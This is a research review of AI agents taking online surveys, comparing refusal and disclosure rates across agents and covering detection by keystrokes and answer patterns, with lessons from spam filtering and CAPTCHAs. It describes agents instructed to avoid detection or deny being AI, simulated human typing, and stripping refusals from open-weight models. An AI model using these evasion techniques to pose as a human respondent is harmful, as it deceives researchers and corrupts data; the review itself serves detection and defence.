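Gemini refused all 90 times because the consent form indicated that the study needed authentic human responses. Claude refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. When it refused the ordinary version, it objected that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. It completed more surveys when the instruction supplied an opinion. Perplexity has a zero in the last row because its agent enters text by pasting and got stuck.

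Telling the agents to avoid detection mostly backfired. Claude and Perplexity together completed 24 of 60 surveys when told just to fill them in, but only 9 of 60 when told not to be detected.

The survey also asked which AI tools, if any, the participant had used. Claude named itself in 33 of the 35 surveys it completed, named ChatGPT in one and denied using AI in one. Perplexity reported AI use in 27 of its 28. Only 2 of the 270 runs therefore produced a completed survey that did not disclose AI use. At least seven of the nine surveys completed under the instruction to avoid detection disclosed it.

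These are unusually good results for a safety-behaviour test, but Xu and Malkin note that an operator could write a more detailed prompt, such as one telling the agent to lie about using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, where they gave three commercial agents, including Perplexity's, short instructions not to admit to being an AI. Their survey contained twelve detection tests, one of which relied on the agent admitting that it used AI. That test did not reliably separate agents from people, though five others did.

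An agent that refuses to answer a survey stays out of the data, but the researcher sees only an abandoned survey and doesn't learn that an agent was taking it. The operator can then try again with another agent.

### Small open-weight models

In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built an agent that ran on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Everything fitted on one computer with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. The agent attempted a test survey 600 times in about three hours and finished most of the runs. It passed the attention checks on both pages in every run that finished, and Panda and colleagues did not count the others.

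One check used questions about images, which these models could not see. The agent passed it by reading the image descriptions in the page's code. When Panda and colleagues replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, the agent's accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, though it still completed the survey. A Qwen model that could also process screenshots kept passing the image check but finished fewer runs.

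The survey ended by asking respondents to acknowledge whether they were an AI. The paper reports no results for this question, which is the closest match to Xu and Malkin's question about AI tools. It sorts failed runs into planning errors and answer errors, with no category for refusals, so it gives no sign that any model declined.

### Why the two studies cannot be compared directly

Commercial agents often refused, while small open-weight models completed their survey easily. This may reflect a gap between hosted and open-weight models, or it may reflect the studies themselves, which differ in almost everything else. Gemini refused because of a consent form, while Panda and colleagues' survey began directly with questions. Panda and colleagues' instructions explained in detail how to work through a page and, in half the runs, required an answer to every question, while Xu and Malkin's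 were one sentence long. Commercial agents also come with instructions from their providers that the user cannot change, whereas Panda and colleagues wrote their agents' instructions from scratch.

The open-weight models were also the developers' ordinary versions, with the safety training that teaches them to refuse still intact. If they never refused, they may have had little training against filling in surveys, or the software may have presented the survey as a series of small form-filling tasks with nothing to object to.

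*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) instructed each agent to answer as a person of a given age and gender, ignore suspicious embedded commands and never acknowledge its instructions. If an agent passes under these conditions, its instructions may have contributed as much as the model did.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood's agent is some evidence that instructions and software matter more than where the model runs. It mainly used o4-mini, a hosted model from OpenAI, and it rarely revealed that it was an AI.

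The agent has two layers. The outer one reads the survey page, turns audio and images into text, and enters the answers with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. The inner one is a language model with an invented identity (including an age, income, state and political party) and a memory of its earlier answers. Its prompt of about 500 words contains general instructions to answer as that person would, with no advice on particular questions.

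Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, each with 300 different identities. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type one number and language models another, o4-mini gave the human answer every time, as did seven of nine other models. The comparison included hosted models and open-weight ones such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The agent also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

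Safety training left one trace in the agent's answers. On a psychological scale that measures a desire for chaos, the agent never endorsed two of the statements, whatever identity it was given. Westwood attributes this to both the model's safeguards and its role, and says a simple change to the prompt fixed it. Researchers could in principle flag respondents who never agree with antisocial statements, but many peaceful people would answer the same way.

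To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without running them through a live survey page. The 99.8% figure therefore measures the answers and provides little evidence about whether the simulated typing and mouse movements would pass a process test.

### Replies from survey researchers and companies

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel, a company's pool of registered participants. Panel companies keep records of each participant's devices and past answers, so an agent would have to build up a believable history and avoid resembling the operator's other agents. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code. According to Westwood's manuscript, only the scripts that submit answers to a survey page were withheld, and the code that generates the answers is public.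 The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

Gordon, the Prolific employee, adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood never compared the agent with real people, which Westwood acknowledges. The lack of a comparison weakens any claim that the agent answers as humans do, but not the finding that it passes the checks researchers use to decide whose answers to keep.

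Gordon also reports that Prolific's detection tool perfectly separated 125 human participants from five agents that took a survey 25 times each. When Retraction Watch asked Westwood about Prolific's research for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood pointed to the company's financial stake and said that outside researchers could not verify the claims because they have no access to the tool. Gordon has invited Westwood to run the agent against the tool, which would be a better test than either side has published.

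Verasight, a panel company, relies mainly on credential tests, according to its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). It requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares participants' details with public records such as the voter file, and limits how many surveys each person can take. None of these checks depends on which model an agent runs. But Mercer's Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), found that no single method reliably solved the problem of bogus respondents. The methods included voter-file matching, according to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026).

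### How many survey respondents are agents

Agents that can pass a survey may still be rare. Zhang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common they are, because they first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed any of the five effective tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% on the service that recruits from MTurk. Some of these failures may come from people, since a person who pastes in an answer or looks one up can also fail.

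The five tests caught every agent that the researchers ran without human help, with one exception. Six agents built by experts who had not seen the survey all failed. So did agents in an open-source framework, which Zhang and colleagues used to avoid any safeguards in the commercial products. The exception was built by an expert who knew all the tests and could practise on them. It was never caught, but each run took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. That cost makes ordinary fraud unprofitable, but not the manipulation of an opinion poll. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

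Other evidence also suggests that agents are still rare on the better platforms. Retraction Watch reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged responses were much worse than those the researchers got from real chatbots, which suggests they came from older scripted bots. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim in its title and also finds that researchers routinely approve such submissions. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* had suggested that bots were already in its Prolific data, but its researchers now accept that the patterns in response times did not establish this.

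### What pasting and typing give away

Zhang and colleagues' most effective test checked for unusually fast or evenly timed keystrokes, too few keystrokes, or inhuman patterns of pasting. On its own, it flagged all the commercial agents that worked without human help and none of the people tested in person.

Xu and Malkin found that pasting also reveals people who get their answers from a chatbot. In July and August 2025 they recorded what 250 paid participants typed, copied and pasted. A single copy or paste was weak evidence of chatbot use, since about 31% of participants did one or the other. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a higher share, 45%, on one page of a Prolific pilot. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged participants who had copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, had pasted into the survey at least once for every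 open question, or had admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

Xu and Malkin's MTurk figure is about twice Zhang and colleagues' and five times the Prolific-funded study's. But the three studies ran at different times and measured different things. Xu and Malkin designed theirs to catch people using chatbots, who are probably much more numerous than agents, and they could not confirm who had really used AI. MTurk is also in decline, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

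Blocking paste did not help much. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Claude's browser agent was unaffected because it entered text without pasting. Unlike an ordinary typist, it also produced no keyboard events.

Whichever model an agent runs on, its operator can try to get past such tests with software that types one key at a time, as Westwood's agent does.

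### Patterns across a whole set of answers

Researchers who have only the finished answers can look for AI-written text instead. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, built a benchmark called ASURRE to test this. They added AI-written answers to three surveys from before 2020, early enough that people must have written the original answers. Some of the added answers were polished versions of a person's answer, and others came from a model that saw only the question. The hardest to detect came from agents that imitated a real participant. A model first wrote a profile of the participant's style, mood and typical answer length, and an agent then filled in the survey in that character.

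Wang, Mamaev and Leckie scored six existing text detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI submission as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. When the AI answered from the question alone, the best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93, but when it imitated respondents, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61.

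Each of an agent's answers looked human on its own, but its answers taken together did not. On a survey about mental health at work, agents typically answered all ten open questions, while people typically answered two. Agents' answers were also more uniform in length, rarely as short as a word or two, and slightly closer to the wording of the question. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie compared each respondent with five known humans on these four measures and used whichever measure looked most suspicious. This raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75.

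The test outperforms the best existing detectors but would still miss most agents. With a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 27.7% of AI submissions, compared with 12.0% for those detectors. In the first section's example of 1,000 agents and 10,000 humans, it would catch 277 agents and wrongly flag 500 people, so about 36% of the flagged accounts would be AI.

The method also needs several open questions and a few answers known to come from people. The average score fell to about 0.66 when the researchers removed half the questions, and it fell by the same amount when they told the agents to skip some questions and keep their answers short. They did not test an operator who sets out to defeat all four measures. On the other hand, their agents imitated real participants whose answers a model had already read, while most operators would have to invent a character.

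The method worked about equally well on agents running Claude, Gemini and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with scores of 0.89 to 0.91 on the mental health survey. None of its four measures relies on a refusal, which is encouraging for researchers who worry about open-weight models. But nobody has tried the method on a refusal-free model. Fafuła's abliterated models wrote longer sentences than the originals, so abliteration might shift some of the measures a little.

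### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compared a model with a refusal-free copy of itself. A researcher could do so by running an open-weight model with the same agent software, instructions and survey before and after removing its refusals. Any consistent difference in how often the two versions completed the survey would then come from the edit.

The original model must sometimes decline surveys, or the edit would have no refusals to remove. The small models in Panda and colleagues' study may never decline them. The survey would need an ordinary version and one that asks for human answers only, and both should end by asking whether the respondent is an AI. Half the runs would include an instruction to deny being an AI, to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of an instruction any operator can add.

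The researcher should also test a third copy, with an edit of similar size that leaves the refusals alone. If that copy behaved like the refusal-free one, general damage to the model would be a more likely explanation than the missing refusals. About 60 runs for each combination of copy, survey and instructions would usually be enough to detect a rise in the completion rate from 50% to 75%. Three copies, two surveys and two sets of instructions would require about 720 runs, slightly more than Panda and colleagues completed in an afternoon.

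If the original model declined the human-only survey and the refusal-free copy completed it, an operator could avoid refusals like Claude's and Gemini's by using an edited open-weight model. That outcome is likely but not certain, because abliteration targets refusals of harmful requests, and declining a survey for lack of personal opinions may be a different behavior. If both copies declined, asking for human answers would deter more agents than the rest of the evidence suggests, at least until operators changed their instructions. If the refusal-free copy completed the survey but still admitted to being an AI when asked at the end, that question would be worth keeping to catch operators who forget to tell their agents to lie.

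## Which defences against email spam lasted

Mail providers have fought automated senders for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured how well several of their defences worked. Spammers, like the operators of AI agents, can change their software once they know about a test, so the history of spam gives some idea of how quickly people adapt and which tests still work once they have.

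### Filters that learn from words

Early spam filters relied mainly on hand-written rules. Graham (2002) found in *A Plan for Spam* that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in a test collection and flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. Stricter rules, meant to catch the last few percent of spam, also flagged more legitimate messages. Searching Twitter for "as an AI language model" is the same kind of rule as searching email for "click".

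Graham instead wrote a program that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It gave each word a spam probability *p*:

*p* = (*b* / *B*) / (*b* / *B* + 2 × *g* / *G*)

*b* and *g* are the number of times the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the number of messages of each kind. Doubling *g* makes the filter less likely to flag legitimate mail. If there are 4,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, its probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005), or about 95%.

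For a new message, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and combines them:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …)

It treats the message as spam if *P* is above 90%. In Graham's mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 99% and "shortest" about 4.7%. A message with only those two telling words would score (0.99 × 0.047) / (0.99 × 0.047 + 0.01 × 0.953), or 83%, and would get through. Adding "sorry", at 8.2%, would lower the score to about 30%.

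Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. It had learned from Graham's own mail, so the results might have been worse for other people. Graham considered this personal training an advantage, because a spammer could not know which words the recipient's friends used. *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version that also considered where a word appeared. It gave "free" a spam probability of 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body.

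### Padding and pictures

The example with "shortest" and "sorry" shows how to get past such a filter. One spam message got past Graham's filter by luck, because it mentioned several programming languages and the surname of one of his friends. Spammers soon began adding harmless words to their messages on purpose. This works better against a filter that many people share than against one trained on a single person's mail.

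Around 2006, many spammers put their sales pitches in images, where word filters could not read them. Filter developers added software that reads text in images, and spammers then distorted the letters, much as websites did in CAPTCHAs. Spammers also varied their text automatically. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that built every message from templates and word lists so that each was different.

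Each trick for catching spam worked for a while, but filters that keep learning from new mail have remained useful. Graham noted that a disguised spelling of a rude word soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because hardly anyone except spammers spells it that way. These filters depend on recipients reporting the spam they receive. Someone who tests whether a chat partner is an AI by asking for a sentence it might refuse to write rarely learns whether they judged the answer correctly, so they cannot improve the test in the same way.

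Graham also expected filters to succeed because spammers have to deliver a sales pitch, however they disguise it. That helps against an AI agent that advertises something, but an agent that only writes friendly comments to build up an account's history has no pitch to detect.

### Greylisting

Greylisting tests the sender's behaviour instead of the message's content. When an unfamiliar computer tries to deliver mail, the receiving server returns a temporary error. Ordinary mail software tries again later, but many spam programs move on to the next address.

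Evan Harris announced greylisting in June 2003, calling it more than 97% effective and "resistant to spammer adaptation". Nelson (2003), in *New proposal for spam blocking*, replied the same day that 97% seemed high. *Spam blocking with greylisting* (2003) predicted that spam programs would eventually start retrying, but said the delay would still help because a blacklist might identify the sender before the second attempt.

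Spammers adapted much more slowly than that article expected. In *Greylisting Still Works* (2011), Levine examined the records of one mail server. About half the computers it turned away in a recent week never tried again, compared with about two thirds over the whole year. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown of several botnets that did not retry. These figures are for computers, so they don't show what share of spam messages greylisting stopped.

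In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested 11 samples of malicious software in 2015. The samples came from four families that together sent about 70% of the world's spam. Greylisting completely stopped three of the families, which sent about 43% of the world's spam. The fourth, Kelihos, waited at least 300 seconds and tried again. Popular greylisting software delays mail by 300 seconds by default, so Kelihos's developers probably designed it with greylisting in mind.

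Pagani and colleagues also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists a dead mail server first and a working one second. Kelihos tried only the first server and gave up, while the other three families got through. No family could get past both defences, even though both had been publicly known for years.

A spammer with millions of addresses loses little when some servers reject the mail, which may explain why so few spammers adapted. An operator who wants an agent to use one website has a much stronger reason to adapt. The operator of the Wikipedia agent, for example, found a way around the Claude refusal string within a week. A refusal test may therefore last longer on a small forum that operators hardly care about than on a large platform or in a paid survey.

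Greylisting also delays legitimate mail. At one university department with a five-minute delay, only half of the messages that were eventually delivered arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. Some of these messages were probably spam, but Pagani and colleagues also sent messages from ten webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay, and two of the services stopped retrying before their messages were accepted. Mail administrators can reduce the problem by exempting well-known providers.

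### Charging computing work

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed limiting spam by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer tries one number after another until a mathematical function of the number, the recipient's address and the time gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes a long time, but the recipient can check it almost instantly.

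In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spamming unattractive. They first considered a spammer who buys computers that each cost about $1 a day to own and run, and who wants to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had in the past charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents a message. If that price returned, a computer sending 2,000 messages a day would earn the required $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep the computer from sending more.

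Spammers could also hijack other people's computers, as many already did. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them. To keep spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, a puzzle would have to limit each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, so it would need to take almost six minutes to solve for each message.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 250 a day left little room for people who sent more than average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the limit, the puzzles would have prevented 0.62% or 1.56% of them from sending their usual mail in a day. Many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending several messages, and measured by the hour, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of customers.

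Honest senders would thus have run into the limit, while spammers used electricity and computers that other people paid for. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable. The article also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with sender reputations. A computer that starts sending mail for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam, so a server could treat new senders more strictly. But a server with this much information about senders can already filter their mail without a puzzle.

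Puzzles would be an even weaker deterrent to AI agents. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, 43 seconds of computer time costs about 0.05 cents. Westwood estimated that an agent can complete a survey for about five cents, so the puzzle would raise the operator's costs by only 1%.

### What a spam message earned

Whether a cost deters spammers depends on how much they earn from each message. To measure this, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet by running eight of the machines that relayed instructions from its controllers to the computers sending the spam. They changed the links in some messages to lead to a copy of Storm's online pharmacy, which took no money or personal details. The pharmacy campaign lasted 26 days.

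| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $98 each. A spammer breaks even when the cost of a message equals what it earns on average:

break-even cost per message = share of messages that lead to a sale × income per sale

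This campaign would have earned (28 / 347,590,389) × $97.57, or about $0.0000079, per message, which is $7.86 per million messages. A spammer who kept half of that as commission could have spent no more than $3.93 per million without losing money.

Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, sending the campaign's messages would have cost about ten times the revenue they brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day. They also warned against applying results from one botnet to spam in general.

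At these earnings, a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have made the campaign unprofitable. The earnings also greatly change the result of Laurie and Clayton's calculation for purchased computers. At $7.86 per million messages, a computer would have to send about 254,000 messages a day to earn $2, and a puzzle that takes about a third of a second would prevent that. Honest senders would hardly notice the delay. However, Storm ran on hijacked computers, so the objection about hijacked machines still applies.

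Under the same formula, a better filter that halves the number of messages people see also halves the break-even cost. A spammer whose costs are close to that limit then has to stop or find a cheaper way to send, but one whose costs are almost zero can send twice as many messages. Kanich and colleagues write that content filters did drive spammers to send more.

The same calculation applies to AI agents that earn money. If a survey pays $1.50 and accepts half of an agent's submissions, the operator breaks even at a cost of 75 cents per attempt, almost 100,000 times the spammer's break-even cost. A charge just large enough to make spam unprofitable would barely affect this operator, who could also afford to buy some kinds of verified account or pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. The calculation is less useful for propaganda, because a government-funded operator does not need to make a profit.

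### Banks and hosting companies

Spammers also depend on other businesses, and disrupting those can raise their costs. Savage (2013), one of the researchers in the Storm study, describes a later project, published in 2011, to find which of these businesses would be easiest to disrupt. The researchers posed as customers and bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and software advertised in spam.

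Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Spammers could register a new web address for less than a dollar and replace a server quickly, but opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks. Over the next four months, many sellers changed banks, but almost all stayed within the same small group.

The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to these few banks. They had not tested the idea and expected political difficulties, but it would have threatened the sellers' income whatever the spam said. In one breakdown Savage gives, profit was only 16.3% of revenue, so the business could not absorb a long interruption.

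A survey company can use the same weakness by paying participants only after it has checked their answers. Withholding payment would do little against CopyCop, the network of pro-Russian news sites, because the network needs readers but no customers.

Shutting down a hosting company had a more immediate effect on spam. On 11 November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled six major botnets, according to Clayton's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper. Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%. By January it had risen 156% from its low point, to about three quarters of its earlier level, and by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown, it had fully recovered.

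Later shutdowns helped for even less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam took less than a month to recover when the provider 3FN went offline, and two days when Real Host did. Spammers had probably learned not to rely on a single provider.

The spam that disappeared with McColo was also unusually easy to catch. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* examines the mail reaching a British internet provider before and after the shutdown. Spam fell sharply, but some improvised detection methods were disproportionately affected and, according to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), "became less effective after the shutdown".

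Something similar could happen if providers of hosted models banned more of the operators who misuse them. Websites would have fewer agents to deal with, but refusal tests would catch a smaller share of those that remained.

### Sender reputation and authentication

Mail servers also judge senders by their past behaviour. A blacklist records the addresses of computers that have sent spam, so that mail servers can reject messages from them without reading them. Kanich and colleagues checked one such list for the 40,864 Storm computers that had reported on their deliveries, and found 81% of them on it. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders. The rest of the listed computers were typically added within an hour and a half afterwards.

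Spammers responded by switching to newly hijacked computers, which had no bad reputation yet. They could also forge the sender's address to borrow the good reputation of a bank or a well-known shop. Three standards, introduced from the mid-2000s onwards, make such forgery harder:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
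- With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's server can check.
- With DMARC, the domain's owner tells other servers what to do with mail that fails these checks or whose visible sender address does not match them.

These standards tie each message to a domain, so complaints about one message count against later messages from the same domain. They don't show whether the sender is honest. A spammer can register a domain, set up all three correctly and send authenticated spam.

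In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, which shows that senders complied or that Gmail rejected their mail. Spam did not necessarily fall by the same amount, because some spammers will have authenticated their mail too.

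Filtering by sender reputation has lasted better than testing for a spam program's habits. A spammer can change those habits by editing a line of code, but to escape a bad reputation they have to get a new domain or computer and build up a good record with it, which takes time and limits how much they can send at first. A website could treat AI agents similarly by restricting what new accounts may do. This would work equally well on refusal-free models, but it would also inconvenience every honest newcomer.

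### Spam written by AI

Language models make it easy to write every spam message from scratch, which weakens filters that look for repeated wording. The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025. The estimate covers only messages that Barracuda caught, so it can't show whether AI-written spam gets through more often. It also depends on a text classifier that can make mistakes.

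Refusals probably do little to prevent this, because a request for an ordinary advertisement, like Stop News's requests for translations, contains little that would make a hosted model refuse. Spammers who want help with an obvious fraud have more reason to use a refusal-free model.

Google has said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. This is Google's own figure, and it is hard to interpret without the share of legitimate mail that Gmail blocks. A filter that checks the sender's history, the links and other users' complaints as well as the text should be less affected by better writing than one that checks only the text. An AI can improve a spam message's grammar, but the message must still come from some server and usually has to lead the reader to a website or a phone number.

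### What mail providers can do that others cannot

Mail providers can compare messages across a huge number of recipients. In 2010 Google's business mail service was processing more than 3 billion connections a day. If thousands of people receive similar messages from a new domain, the pattern may reveal the spammer even when each message looks harmless. Someone judging a single chat partner sees only one conversation and may have no history of the partner to check.

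A mail server can also hold a suspicious message for five minutes while a blacklist updates, but a person in a chat expects an answer within seconds. Mistakes are easier to correct in email too, because a provider can put a doubtful message in a spam folder where the recipient may still find it. Asking a human date to write a slur, or accusing them of being a bot, is much harder to undo.

Large social networks resemble mail providers more than small forums do. They can compare many accounts, delay a new user's first posts and collect complaints from other users. A small forum has too few accounts to do this well on its own, but it could share information with other forums, as mail servers do through blacklists.

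## CAPTCHAs from distorted letters to AI agents

Free email services were among the first websites to use CAPTCHAs, because bots were opening thousands of accounts a minute. Yahoo asked everyone who signed up to retype a distorted word. A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University created the puzzle and set out the theory behind it in *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003).

The group had seen the problem at first hand in 1999, when the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, and students at MIT responded with one of their own the next day. Both universities finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000.

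### A test built on an unsolved problem

Von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and marks tests that most people can pass and current computer programs can't. Nobody can prove that software will never pass such a test, so the group borrowed an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers count a code as secure if breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. A CAPTCHA likewise depends on a problem that AI researchers agree is hard, such as reading distorted text. The group called this a "win-win situation" because either websites keep a working test or someone writes a program that passes it and so makes progress on the AI problem.

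The definition also requires the test's code and data to be public, so that a programmer knows everything except which random puzzle comes next. A test that relies on a secret set of pictures would not qualify, because someone who obtained the pictures could pass it without advancing AI.

In theory, even a small gap between people and programs is enough, because a website can set several puzzles. If the best program solves a puzzle 10% of the time, it will solve two in a row only 1% of the time. In general, a visitor who solves each puzzle with probability *p* will solve at least *k* out of *m* puzzles with this probability:

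Σ C(*m*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *i*), added up for every *i* from *k* to *m*

C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* puzzles out of *m*. The website picks *m* and *k* so that most people pass and most programs fail. The closer the two groups' values of *p* are, the more puzzles this takes.

### How the puzzles were broken

Yahoo's puzzle, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word from a list of 850. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read it correctly 92% of the time. The same program solved Gimpy, a harder puzzle with several overlapping words, 33% of the time. The short list helped because the program only had to decide which of the 850 words was in the picture.

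Other websites distorted their letters more heavily, but by 2011 Elie Bursztein, Matthieu Martin and John Mitchell could break 13 of 15 text CAPTCHAs from popular websites. They counted a CAPTCHA as broken if their program solved 1% of the puzzles. A program with that success rate has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

By 2014 Google's software could read the distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA, with 99.8% accuracy, according to the Rutgers University notes. Google had developed the software to read house numbers in Street View photographs. The win-win argument held up well here, because the software that defeated the test also gave Google a way to improve its maps.

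Websites then switched to photographs, asking visitors, for example, to pick out every picture of a bus. The best-known early attack on these puzzles, by Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues in 2016, solved 70.78% of Google's image puzzles and 83.5% of Facebook's, according to *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026). In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zürich solved 100% of Google's, using software that had learned to recognise only 13 kinds of object from about 14,000 labelled pictures.

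Newer software doesn't have that limit. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two free image models that can look for any object named in the instructions, with no training on CAPTCHAs. The models ran on an ordinary laptop and passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions.

| Year | Researchers | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Mori and Malik | EZ-Gimpy, one distorted word | 92% |
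| 2003 | Mori and Malik | Gimpy, overlapping words | 33% |
| 2011 | Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell | 15 text CAPTCHAs | 13 broken |
| 2014 | Google | reCAPTCHA text | 99.8% |
| 2016 | Sivakorn and colleagues | reCAPTCHA images | 70.78% |
| 2024 | Plesner and colleagues | reCAPTCHA images | 100% |
| 2026 | Sivakorn and Gottlieb | reCAPTCHA images, whole sessions | 92.6% |

The researchers measured different things, so these figures do not form a single trend. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's study, for instance, the image models got 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other exactly right. They passed so many sessions partly because reCAPTCHA seems to accept near misses, and partly because it sets another puzzle after a wrong answer. A program that is right 43.5% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Letting visitors try again until they succeed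 therefore narrows the gap between people and programs, which von Ahn and colleagues suggested widening by repeating puzzles.

### Scoring visitors in the background

Google began to rely less on puzzles in 2014, when it introduced the "I'm not a robot" checkbox. In 2018 it added a version with nothing to click, which gives each visitor a score from 0 (very suspicious) to 1 (very likely human). The website's owner decides how low a score has to be before the visitor gets a puzzle or is turned away.

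The score depends partly on the visitor's browsing history. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that people signed in to a Google account with a good reputation could pass without seeing any pictures. For the 2026 study, Sivakorn and Gottlieb used a new browser profile each time, with no Google account or history, and reCAPTCHA consistently showed them image puzzles.

This scoring does not fit the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, because Google keeps the details secret and a program that gets a high score has not solved any hard problem in AI. It is more like the sender reputations that mail servers use, and it puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage. Someone who deletes their cookies or uses a private window looks much like a bot with a new browser profile, so they will probably have to solve more puzzles than other people.

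A poor score may also outweigh correct answers. In the 37 sessions that Sivakorn and Gottlieb's software failed, reCAPTCHA typically kept setting puzzles until the software reached the study's limit of 20. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this to reCAPTCHA still classing the software as suspicious, rather than to wrong answers. But the software passed 99.5% of the sessions that contained only the easier type of puzzle, and 86% to 88% of those in which at least half the puzzles were the harder type. Wrong answers therefore probably contributed, unless reCAPTCHA gives the harder type to visitors it has already classed as suspicious.

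### Paying for solutions

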